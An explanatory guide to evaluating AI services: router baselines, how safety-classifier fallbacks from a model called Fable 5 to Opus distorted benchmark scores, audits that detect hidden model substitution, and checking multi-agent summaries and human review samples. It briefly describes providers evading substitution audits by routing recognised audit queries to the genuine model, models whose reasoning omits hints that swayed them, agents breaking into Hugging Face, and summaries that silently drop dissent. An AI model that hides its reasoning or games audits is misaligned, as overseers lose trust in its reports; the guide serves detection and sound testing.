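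Training labels can mislead a router even when the grading is perfect. If three models answer a question correctly and the label credits only one, the router learns an arbitrary preference. *Breaking the Tie* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting the label among all the models that were right, giving more weight to those that also do well on similar questions.

### A test procedure

A developer can test a router on a sample of real requests:

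1. **Grade every model the same way.** Have each candidate model answer every question, and use answer keys or unit tests where they exist. Garg and Sagtani recommend a length limit that cuts off fewer than 5% of answers. If some questions need a judge, report them separately.
2. **Set the baselines on separate questions.** Use one part of the sample to choose the best single model, the best pair for the random choice and the best model for each type of task. Keep the rest for the test.
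3. **Run the router and calculate the random baseline at equal cost.** Record which model answers each question, since a score obtained through a router describes a mix of models that can change. If the cheap model costs $10 per 1,000 questions, the strong one $110 and the router $40, the random choice should use the strong model (40 − 10) ÷ (110 − 10) = 30% of the time. If the two models are right 75% and 85% of the time, the baseline is 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 85 = 78%. A router that scores 77% is worse than random.
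4. **Allow for chance.** With 800 questions, the margins in the commercial test were mostly 2 to 3 points, so detecting a one-point difference would take several thousand. When Lee repeated an identical test, 5.4% of the individual scores changed. Most of the changes cancelled out, but at that rate a model's total on 294 questions would typically move by about four.
5. **Break the results down by difficulty.** Group the questions by how many models got them right. For each group, report the router's accuracy, its cost and how often it chose the strong model. Do this within each type of task as well, because a router that only recognises mathematics can appear to recognise difficulty.
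6. **Calculate cost in two ways.** Use the actual cost of each answer, then each model's average cost. If the router beats the baseline only on actual cost, it may be saving the strong model for short answers.
7. **Leave room for error before deployment.** Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, studied routers that had to meet targets for accuracy and for the share of questions answered. The cheapest configuration that passed a trial missed a target on new questions 32% of the time, partly because choosing the cheapest favours configurations that barely passed. Requiring each target to be beaten by 5 points, and favouring configurations with more room to spare, cut this to 7%. A 10-point margin cut it to 2%, and a suitable configuration was still available in 86% of cases, compared with 92% without a margin.

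## Finding out which model produced an answer

Anyone testing a router needs a record of which model answered each question. In the evaluations of Claude Fable 5 in June and July 2026, for example, a second model wrote some of the answers that testers collected, and Fable's ranking depended on how they counted those answers.

### Two models behind one name

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a few trusted partners could use, but with more safeguards. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect possible misuse, check requests for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. At launch, when these safeguards triggered, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, would answer instead of Fable 5. Anthropic expected this to happen in under 5% of sessions.

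*Claude's Benchmark Problems* (The Batch, 2026) reports that flagged requests were handled differently depending on how testers accessed the model. Most testers used the API, which lets programs send requests to the model. The API returned a refusal unless the tester had turned on a fallback to Opus 4.8. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, switched to Opus 4.8 automatically and recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. A tester who saved only the answers therefore recorded two models' work under one model's name.

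### How the counting rule decided the result

Suppose Fable answers 90 of 100 questions and gets 72 right, and the other ten are flagged and fall back to Opus, which gets five right. Fable's score is 77% if Opus's answers count, 72% if they count as failures, and 80% if the tester leaves out the flagged questions.

The benchmarking company Vals AI got so many refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions that it ran its tests with Opus 4.8 as a fallback (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). It also published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. It did the same in September for a later version (*Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026).

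| Vals AI's test | Fallback answers counted | Counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work in a command line) | 85.02% | 79.03% |

On GPQA Diamond, the change of rule cut Fable's score from 93.18% to 55.6% and moved it from second place to 94th. The 37.6-point difference, about two-fifths of the original score, comes from questions that Opus answered correctly. Opus therefore received at least 37.6% of the questions, and at most 44.4%, because Fable got 55.6% right by itself. This means Fable answered between 56% and 62% of the questions and was right on at least 89% of those. It was good at science, and its 94th place mostly reflects how often the classifiers sent questions to Opus.

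The overall index hardly changed because few of its tasks triggered the classifiers. A biology laboratory that looked only at the index would be badly wrong to conclude that fallbacks didn't matter, although that conclusion would be true for a law firm.

Artificial Analysis (2026), another benchmarking company, ranked Fable first on its index with a blended score of 64.9, and disclosed that about 8% of the tasks had fallen back to Opus. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Fable scored 53%, with 9% of the questions falling back. Opus alone scored just under 46%. If Opus did about as well on the questions that fell back, it contributed about four of Fable's 53 points, and Fable would still have led without them.

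Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated the tasks Fable worked on alone from those that safeguards had diverted partly or wholly to Opus. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it worked on alone, while GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the same tasks and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. The pass rate on the diverted tasks was 17.6%. Across both groups, the pass rate was 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5.

The difference between 22.8% and 17.6% doesn't reliably measure how much the switch lowered performance, because the diverted tasks were largely scientific and may have been harder. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that about 15% of the tasks were diverted, yet the evaluators reported refusals on about 35%. These two percentages presumably count different things.

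### Refusals that look like answers

A tester can also miss refusals. Caura.ai's *Fable 5 out-fights every rival on the board* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models grade each other's answers. At least four of the company's 110 requests to Fable came back empty, but its software reported that all 110 had succeeded, because the API returns a refusal as a technically successful reply with no text. All four were basic biology questions, such as how mitosis differs from meiosis.

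In the next run, which had 200 questions, the software flagged six blank answers but still counted their scores, about 1 out of 10 each, in Fable's average. Fable came third with 8.35, behind Opus 4.8 with 8.48, even though Fable had won a larger share of its head-to-head comparisons than any other model. Without the blanks, Fable's average would have been about 8.58, enough for first place.

The opposite problem can arise in Claude Code, where a flagged request to Fable normally produces an answer from Opus rather than a refusal. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, tested Fable there on 200 tasks that involved fixing security flaws, inspected the conversations and found no refusals. This doesn't establish that Fable wrote every answer, and Compagna doesn't mention checking the log for switches to Opus. There may have been none, since repairing code is defensive work.

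The harness, the software that runs the model through a test, also affects how often the classifiers intervene. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time on one biology benchmark in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Another model, Claude Opus 5, usually refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi. Two teams running the same questions on the same model in different harnesses could therefore measure different mixtures.

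### Why testers disagreed in July

Fable was available for only three days at first. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to the model, and Anthropic withdrew it for all users because the company couldn't check their nationality in real time. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier, aimed at a technique that Amazon researchers had used to get round the safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that this classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

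BridgeBench, a coding benchmark, then reported that Fable's debugging score had dropped from 86.2 to 25.9. Only 3 of the benchmark's 12 TypeScript tasks had reached Fable, and BridgeBench scored the nine fallbacks as zero. Three perfect scores and nine zeros would average 25, so the zeros are enough to explain the drop. Fable's rating barely changed on the voting website Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena.

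These results are compatible. BridgeBench tested Fable only on the kind of work that the new classifier tended to flag, and gave no credit for the replacement's answers. Arena's visitors ask about many subjects, and a fallback answer can still win a vote. If 5% of requests went to Opus, and Opus won 50% of those comparisons where Fable would have won 60%, Fable's overall win rate would fall by only half a percentage point. Neither result shows that Fable itself had become worse at debugging. BridgeBench's result does show that a TypeScript developer might seldom get an answer from Fable, which nobody could learn from Arena's votes.

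A third tester, Mercor, got a result between the other two. Its *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a drop of about 10 points on its software engineering benchmark, to 54.8%. Nearly all of the drop came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults from a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Scores for connecting software systems fell by 2 points, and scores for office work by agents were flat.

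Mercor suggests that the relaunched model struggles with diagnosis. More fallbacks could also explain the drop, but there would have to be a lot of them. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on the whole benchmark, and if it does about that well on diagnosis, roughly four in five of the diagnosis tasks would have had to move from Fable to Opus. Mercor could settle the question by publishing the number of fallbacks.

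Comparisons over time also need to use the same tasks on both dates. BridgeBench had earlier announced that another model, Claude Opus 4.6, had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3% on its hallucination test, and called the model "nerfed". According to Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized*, the computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks common to both runs, the scores had barely changed.

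### The safeguards that users could not see

Some reports from Fable's launch week accused Anthropic of secretly weakening the model. They were largely right about individual requests, since users couldn't see when the safeguards applied, but Anthropic had published the policy in Fable's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. The card described safeguards against requests to help develop advanced language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes its statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

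In these cases Anthropic would make Fable less effective, for example by altering the user's prompt or steering the model's internal activity, rather than hand over to another model. Fable would still have produced the answer, so even a perfect log of model names would have shown nothing unusual. Anyone who benchmarked Fable on building training systems in those first days may have measured a deliberately weakened model.

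In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because users can probe a visible one for weaknesses, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be narrower and released sooner, with few false alarms. Hiding the safeguard had a real security advantage, but it left researchers unable to tell a weak model from a restricted one. On 11 June, after an outcry, Anthropic apologised and promised that flagged requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as Willison reported. The changelog in Anthropic's revised system card records the replacement.

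### Anthropic's current policy

The fallback rules now cover Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Requests about offensive hacking techniques may fall back to Opus 4.8. Requests about sensitive biology and chemistry, or about a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models, may fall back to Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no answer from any model.

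In Anthropic's apps, switching is on by default, and users see a notice and a label with the name of the model that answered. If users turn switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Developers using the API have to set up fallbacks themselves.

A tester could overlook that after a switch in the apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back, so Opus may also answer many harmless messages after the flagged one. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an attached document can trigger a fallback even when the question is harmless.

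The policy also changes over time. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. The remaining flagged requests went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Blended biology scores from June and September therefore measure different services, even if nobody retrained Fable.

### A broken router at the GPT-5 launch

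Switching between models can go wrong even when no safety rule triggers it. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) explains that GPT-5, launched in August 2025, was a set of models in ChatGPT, with a router that chose between quick answers and slower reasoning. Many users thought it was a single model. Users soon posted examples of its simple mistakes in mathematics and geography.

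Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-5's router had been out of action for "a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*. Some requests that needed the reasoning model hadn't reached it. Altman also said OpenAI was changing how the router chose between models, so a test a week later would have measured a different mixture of models even if the router was working. OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o for paying users and promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

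### Testing for a hidden substitute

Anthropic and OpenAI have at least described their switching between models, but a reseller of other firms' models might substitute a cheaper one without telling customers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of the services failed an identity check. One sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

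Asking the model for its name is a poor test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models named their family at best, and rarely their size. A provider can also add a hidden instruction telling the model to give another name. Writing style is a better clue. Earlier research had trained classifiers that told different models apart about 98% of the time, and told larger models from smaller ones in the same series about 80% of the time. But Cai and colleagues found that such classifiers did no better than chance when a provider had substituted a quantised copy of the original model, stored with less precise numbers to make it cheaper to run.

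They also tried a statistical test that compares answers from the suspect service with answers from a trusted copy of the model. It calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Similarity here is the number of positions where two answers have the same token (a word or part of one). If one model wrote both sets, the result should be close to zero. To see how large the result could be by chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates it each time.

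The test worked best on large models when the provider had replaced every answer. When only 20% of the answers came from a quantised copy, it flagged the provider about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one.

Zhang and colleagues designed their audit, called IRIS, to detect such partial substitution. It asks for random numbers or strings, such as eight random digits. Models are bad at being random, and each has its own habits. The auditor first collects strings from a trusted source of the advertised model and from likely substitutes, and trains a classifier on them. Each string from the suspect service then gets a score:

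score = −log(estimated probability that the advertised model wrote it)

A high score means the string is unusual for the advertised model. If the service always uses a substitute, averaging a few scores reveals the substitution. Among 17 models available through OpenRouter, eight queries were enough to distinguish almost perfectly between services running the advertised model and those running a substitute. Identifying the model took more queries, with accuracy rising from 68% after one query to 98% after 32.

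For partial substitution, the audit counts *tells*, which are strings with scores above a set threshold. Suppose the substitute handles a share ε of requests and produces a tell with probability q, while the advertised model almost never does. The number of queries needed to see at least one tell, with a chance δ of missing the substitution, is

queries = ln(1/δ) ÷ (ε × q)

If the substitute handles 10% of requests and half of its strings give it away, each query has a 5% chance of exposing it. Keeping the overall chance of missing it to 5% then takes 3.0 ÷ 0.05 = 60 queries. Halving the substitute's share of requests doubles that number, or quadruples it if the two models' strings are too similar for any single one to clearly give the substitute away.

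The tells also reveal how much traffic the substitute handles:

estimated share = (observed tell rate − advertised model's rate) ÷ (substitute's rate − advertised model's rate)

If a telltale feature appears in 2% of the advertised model's answers, 52% of the substitute's and 17% of the suspect service's, the estimated share of the service's answers that come from the substitute is (0.17 − 0.02) ÷ (0.52 − 0.02), or 30%.

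For typical pairs of distinguishable models, Zhang and colleagues report that about 64 queries were enough to detect substitution of 5% of requests, 32 for 10%, 16 for 20% and 8 for 40%. A real audit would need more queries, because these are the numbers at which a partly substituted batch looked more suspicious than an honest one 95% of the time, which is easier than judging a single service against a fixed threshold. A fixed-threshold test with 80 queries detected 30% substitution 85% of the time and wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest services. This test covered 218 of 272 pairs of models. The other 54 were too hard to distinguish, often because the models were close relatives.

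### What defeats these tests

A provider that recognises the audit's questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues describe this for well-known benchmarks. Requests for random digits could be just as easy to recognise, although Zhang and colleagues did test their method against providers that try to detect it. They also cite research showing that a provider can train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

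IRIS would also probably miss a fallback like Fable's. The formulas assume that the service switches models on randomly chosen requests, but Fable's classifiers respond to the topic. Requests for eight random digits are unlikely to look like biology or hacking, so Fable would answer nearly all of them, and the audit would find nothing wrong even if every question about viruses went to Opus. To detect the fallback, an outsider would need to compare answers on the sensitive topics.

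A difference in outputs doesn't prove that a provider swapped models. Zhang and colleagues compared companies that hosted the same open model and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs, because of differences such as quantisation and low-level software. An auditor who finds a difference should ask the provider about its configuration before accusing it of cheating.

Stronger checks need the provider's help. Some providers return the probability the model gave to each word. This is a more sensitive signal, but auditors need their own copy of the model for comparison, so it doesn't work for proprietary models. Special hardware can also certify which model is running, if the provider chooses to offer it. In Cai and colleagues' test with a small model, using this hardware reduced the number of words processed per second by less than 3% under heavy load.

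### What to log and publish

For every item, the tester should log the model requested, the model that answered, any refusal and its stated reason, the harness and the time. In a long task, the tester should log these at each step, since the model can change partway through. Inspect, a free evaluation tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets testers specify fallback models. If every model declines, Inspect records the refusal and, where available, the category that triggered it. Testers should check empty replies separately before any judge grades them.

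The report should then give the number of fallbacks and at least the first two of these scores:

| What the reader wants to know | How to count |
|---|---|
| What users get with fallback on | Every answer, whichever model wrote it |
| What users get with fallback off | Refusals and fallbacks as failures |
| How capable the named model is | Only items it completed alone, with rivals scored on the same items |

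The first two scores should appear for each subject as well as overall, since an average can hide a subject in which the model rarely answers. The third score needs the most care because, if the classifiers remove the hardest questions, the model's score goes up and cannot fairly be compared with a rival's score on the full test.

If nobody logged which model produced each answer, the score measures the service rather than a particular model. The tester should label it accordingly, for example "Fable 5 in Claude Code, 10 June 2026, fallback on, number of switches unknown".

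## Checking a summary written from other models' outputs

Knowing which model wrote each answer is of limited use to someone who reads only a summary of the answers. A second model usually writes that summary, and it can add errors or leave out the most important finding. Researchers have measured fairly well whether citations support the text, but they know much less about what summaries omit.

### Three uses

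Research agents use summaries to combine their work. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of these agents, uses Anthropic's design as its example. A lead agent divides a question among several sub-agents, which search in parallel and report back. The lead agent then merges their findings into one report with citations.

Researchers also have models read transcripts, the records of everything an agent wrote and did during a test. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days at OpenAI studying how a large group of AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged far more messages than three people could read in that time.

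In the third use, Anthropic and some other companies show users a short summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full reasoning.

### Ten reports become "consistent evidence"

Suppose a user asks whether a new migraine drug works, and a lead agent has ten sub-agents read one trial each. Eight sub-agents report that the drug reduced migraines, in trials of people under 65. The other two report no benefit, in trials of people over 65. The lead agent writes, "Ten trials provide consistent evidence that the drug is safe and reduces migraines", and links to all ten.

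That sentence contains five kinds of error:

| Error | In this example |
|---|---|
| Invented claim | No sub-report covered safety |
| Lost qualification | The benefit appeared only in people under 65 |
| Omitted dissent | Two trials found no benefit |
| Wrong count | Eight trials found a benefit, not ten |
| Citation that doesn't support its sentence | Two of the links lead to trials that contradict it |

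For a reader aged 70, the two trials missing from the summary are the only relevant ones. A majority vote among the sub-agents would have discarded them too. An accurate summary would be only slightly longer: "Eight trials in people under 65 found fewer migraines. Two in people over 65 found no benefit. The reports did not cover safety."

### Do the citations support the text?

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) tested the citations of 14 models. Each model searched the web and wrote reports with links. A program then paired each cited sentence with its link and fetched the page. The researchers checked whether the link worked, and a judge model decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence. To calibrate the judge's decisions about factual support, the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of them by hand.

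| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

These rows span the range of the 11 commercial models. The three open models cited relevant pages less often (61% to 69% of the time) and usually failed to produce a report with any citations. A working link to a relevant page is therefore little evidence that the page supports the sentence citing it.

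The last column measures whether the linked page supports each sentence, not whether the sentence is true. A sentence failed if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the judge uncertain, so a true claim with the wrong link counts as a failure. Two of the method's rules probably made the results look worse. The program applied a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and it checked each link separately, so a sentence that needed two sources could fail on both. The paper mentions 130 questions, but each model seems to have been given only 30, because the models' rates of producing a usable report (83.3%, 96.7% and so on) fit 30 questions and can't come from 130.

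More searching made the citations less accurate. When GPT-5.4 was limited to two tool calls, such as searches, 79% of its citations supported their sentences. This fell to 46% with a limit of ten calls and 17% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 80%, 74% and 58%. The paper's reported drop of about 42% is the average of the two models' falls, 62 and 22 percentage points. The size of the drop is less certain than its direction, because GPT-5.4 scored 48% in the main test, where commercial models made at least 73 calls. That is higher than its score in this experiment at any limit of 30 calls or more.

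### Where the errors enter

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced unsupported sentences to the agent responsible. They studied three open-source research systems in which some agents search, others take notes and a lead agent writes the report. For each unsupported sentence, a judge model compared the lead agent's text with the material that agent had received. If the two matched, the judge moved back one agent and repeated the comparison.

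| System | Sentences supported by their citations | Errors traced to the lead agent | Errors that were invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In the first two systems, most errors were faulty citations. The lead agent had either repeated a fact correctly but lost the link, or relied on a note that never had one. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, often attached a made-up statistic to a real source.

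The lead agent's share of the faults is probably too high, because the search stops at the first fault it finds. AI-Q's note-taking agents made mistakes in 71% of the sentences sampled. If one of them invented a fact and the lead agent then dropped the citation, the search counted only the lead agent's fault. The judge also made mistakes, matching the human label on 76% of 50 sentences.

Summarising one document at a time was much more reliable than combining several. Agents that handled single documents made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the items sampled, while an AI-Q agent that summarised all of a search's results together made them in 62% of its sentences. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave AI-Q's lead agent excerpts from the original pages instead of the notes. The share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and telling the agent not to use uncited information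 had almost the same effect. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gains could be due to chance, but both changes are easy to try.

### How a minority finding disappears

A merging agent can drop a fact that only one sub-agent reported. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) gave one agent in a team a requirement with a unique identifier and checked how far the identifier travelled. In one task, a sub-agent passed on a critical security rule that software could come only from an approved registry. The agent that merged the reports wrote a complete deployment file without the rule, and a reader could not have told from the file that it was missing.

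All four models tested lost the rule's identifier more often in teams where several reports converged than in simple chains. The loss rate per hand-off rose from 3% to 16% for Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, the best model, and from 40% to 65% for Llama 3.1 8B, the worst. These are small models, and stronger ones may lose less. The test also looked for the exact identifier, so an agent that kept the rule but dropped its identifier would have counted as a failure.

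Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, looked for dissenting views that were lost when teams of AI agents answered medical questions. In one case, an agent correctly identified enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, but the merged answer called them normal, as two other agents had. An AI model used as an auditor found that a correct minority view was overruled in 5.1% of cases.

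The 5.1% figure is approximate because the auditor makes errors. Doctors rejected 48 of 200 problems of various kinds that it had flagged, and found six problems it had missed in 200 checks where it had found nothing. If the same error rates applied to overruled minorities, the true figure would be about 0.051 × 0.76 + 0.949 × 0.03, or 6.7%. The rate must be higher still among cases where a minority was right, because most cases had no correct minority to overrule.

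Agreement on the answer can also hide disagreement about the reasons. Three agents in the same study chose the same option using incompatible rules for staging cancer in lymph nodes, and the lead agent described the conflict as a difference in terminology. The auditor found neglected contradictions in 3% of first attempts at a synthesis, 53% of second attempts and 70% of third. Part of this rise may be because the later attempts involved harder cases, if the teams kept talking mainly when they disagreed.

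A system often already contains the evidence that would correct a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs of several agent teams. In 90% of the failed runs from one team, Magentic-One, the record contained contradicting evidence that the agents hadn't used.

Some merging prompts encourage false consensus. The one published in *MAVEN* (2026) calls for a "consensus draft" and allows the model to settle a contradiction by choosing the side with stronger evidence, so the reader may never learn of the contradiction. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) found that telling a model to preserve conflict produced better summaries of conflicting historical accounts. If one source gives 15,000 casualties and another gives 1,500, the summary should report both figures and which source gave each.

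A developer can also have the opinions counted outside the model that writes the summary. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, had a model record each film critic's opinion of the plot, the script and so on. A fixed formula then combined the opinions, and a second model put the result into words. This made weaker models about as good as stronger ones at representing disagreement. However, the formula selects the position closest to all the critics. If it measures closeness by adding up their disagreements, it will pick the majority view on each point. Giving the second model the tally itself, such as "eight for, two against", would be safer.

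Evidence on whether language models drop qualifications when they summarise comes mainly from summaries of human writing. Aghaebe and colleagues cite Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) as evidence that language models overgeneralise, but that work used scientific texts written by people. There seems to be no good measurement of how often models drop qualifications when they summarise other models' reports.

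### Summaries of test transcripts

Model-written analysis of transcripts can find things that a score doesn't show. An analysis of 6,390 transcripts at UK AISI found that one model had refused about 30% of its tasks (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*).

Mohl and colleagues compared this kind of analysis with human reading. They had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for four flaws that make a test result misleading, and people graded a sample of the same transcripts. The last column below shows how many cases a summary would report for each real one if it counted every flag as a case. It equals the share of real cases found divided by the share of flags that were right.

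| Flaw | Model reading the transcripts | Real cases found | Flags that were right | Cases reported per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could see the answer | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 39% | 1.8 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 62% | 0.7 |
| Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 37% | 0.7 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 31% | 1.5 |
| Answer easy to guess | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 62% | 1.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 69% | 0.6 |
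| Broken tools | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 16% | 4.6 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 12% | 1.4 |

A summary based on GPT-5.4's flags would report broken tools nearly five times too often. One cause was that the models lacked context. The CORE-Bench benchmark deliberately leaves software packages uninstalled because installing them is part of the task, but the models mistook this for a fault.

The percentages are rough because people confirmed only 10 to 62 real cases of each flaw. The graders could also see the models' findings, which probably increased agreement. Still, the models found real problems, including CORE-Bench tasks where an agent could read the answer in the code without running it. Researchers can use such tools to decide which transcripts to read, but should base any published count on human-checked cases.

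These tests cover labels on individual transcripts. Summarising thousands of transcripts in prose also requires choosing what to mention and how common to make it sound. No published study seems to have compared such a summary with a careful human reading of the same transcripts.

### Summaries of a model's reasoning

There is even less evidence on reasoning summaries. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared some displayed summaries with the full reasoning and found that the summaries were about a fifth as long. One covered only the formatting of the answer and left out all the mathematics. It is still unknown how often summaries leave out something important.

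Even a perfect summary would omit whatever the reasoning omits. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic gave models hints about the answer and checked whether their reasoning mentioned them. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, but in any model, omissions in the summary compound those in the reasoning. If the reasoning mentions an influence 25% of the time and the summary keeps 80% of those mentions, the user learns of it 20% of the time.

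As with a judge's explanations, a user can test the stated reason by changing the factor it cites and running the request again. If a model supposedly chose a supplier for its low price but still chooses it when the price is raised, price probably wasn't the reason. An agent's action log is better evidence of what it did than the summary of its reasoning.

### Checking the claims, then looking for what is missing

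Checking a summary takes two separate searches, one starting from the summary and one from its sources:

1. Save every sub-report or transcript, with an identifier, before any model merges them.
2. Split the summary into single claims. "Consistent", "most" and "no evidence of" are claims too, and checking them means looking at all the sources.
3. Trace each claim to the sub-report it came from, and then to the original document. Hirsch and colleagues found cases where a searching agent invented a fact and every later agent copied it faithfully, so a comparison with the sub-report alone would have found nothing wrong.
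4. Compare the details. *TeamGym* (2026), a test of how AI teams share information, counts a fact as faithfully passed on only if its value, subject, scope, qualifications and effect are unchanged.
5. Recalculate every count from the saved records.
6. Draw a random sample of the sources, write down the main findings and objections in each, and only then look for them in the summary. Reading the summary first makes it easier to accept its version, especially if it is fluent.

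Steps 2 to 5 can't find omissions, because an omitted finding has no sentence in the summary to trace. Suppose the lead agent in the migraine example had written, "Eight trials found that the drug reduces migraines", with links to those eight. The claim would be true and every citation would support it, but the two negative trials would be missing. A checker would discover them only by opening the other sub-reports.

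With ten sub-reports, someone should read the conclusions of all ten, because if two of them dissent, a random three would miss both 47% of the time. With thousands of transcripts, sampling is the only option. If 5% of the transcripts show a problem and a reader notices it four times in five, each transcript read has a 4% chance of revealing it. Mohl and colleagues calculate that reading about 75 transcripts is then enough to be fairly sure of seeing at least one case. If the reader is a model that notices only half the cases, the number rises to about 120.

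Random samples rarely include rare events. If one transcript in 5,000 shows an agent deleting a customer's data, a sample of 75 has a 1.5% chance of including it. The checker should also search all the transcripts for signs of specific dangers, such as deletion commands, and read any sub-report whose conclusion differs from the rest. If an omission would change the reader's decision, the checker should correct the summary and then test it on a fresh sample, because the first sample can no longer show what else is missing.

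## Using human reviewers to find the errors

People can read only a small share of what an automated system produces, and they miss some of the errors in what they read. How much their review proves depends mainly on which outputs they read and whether they see the automated verdict before forming their own.

### What a sample can detect

If a judge gets 1% of its verdicts wrong, a random sample of 100 will include at least one error 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If reviewers notice only half of the errors they read, they will catch at least one 39% of the time.

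| Random checks | Chance of catching an error: reviewers notice all | Chance of catching an error: reviewers notice half | Upper limit on error rate if they find none: notice all | Upper limit on error rate if they find none: notice half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 3% | 6% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 1% | 2% |
| 600 | 99.8% | 95% | 0.5% | 1% |

The upper limits come from the probability that a sample of n verdicts contains no errors. If the true error rate is e, this probability is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. Reviewers who find no errors in 300 verdicts can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, provided they miss none. If they notice only half of the errors, the limit doubles to 2%.

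Human reviewers could realistically miss that many errors. In an experiment in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), law students checked debt-collection cases for legal defects. Students without AI help caught the defect in 11 of 18 reviews where the creditor had asked the court for more than its original complaint allowed, although they had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case.

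### Why reviewing only the flags is not enough

Many teams have people review only the outputs that an automated check has flagged. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes analysts who regularly reviewed flagged outputs from a marketing assistant, and distinguishes this from a formal review of a sample. Reviewing only flagged outputs can show where the automated check wrongly failed good work, but it can't find bad work that the check wrongly passed.

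The judge in the hundred-answer example failed 34 answers, of which 28 were incorrect. Reviewers who read all 34 would find that 82% of its flags were right. A more lenient judge might fail only 17 answers, of which 14 were incorrect. Again, 82% of its flags would be right, but it would pass 26 of the 40 incorrect answers, compared with 12 for the first judge.

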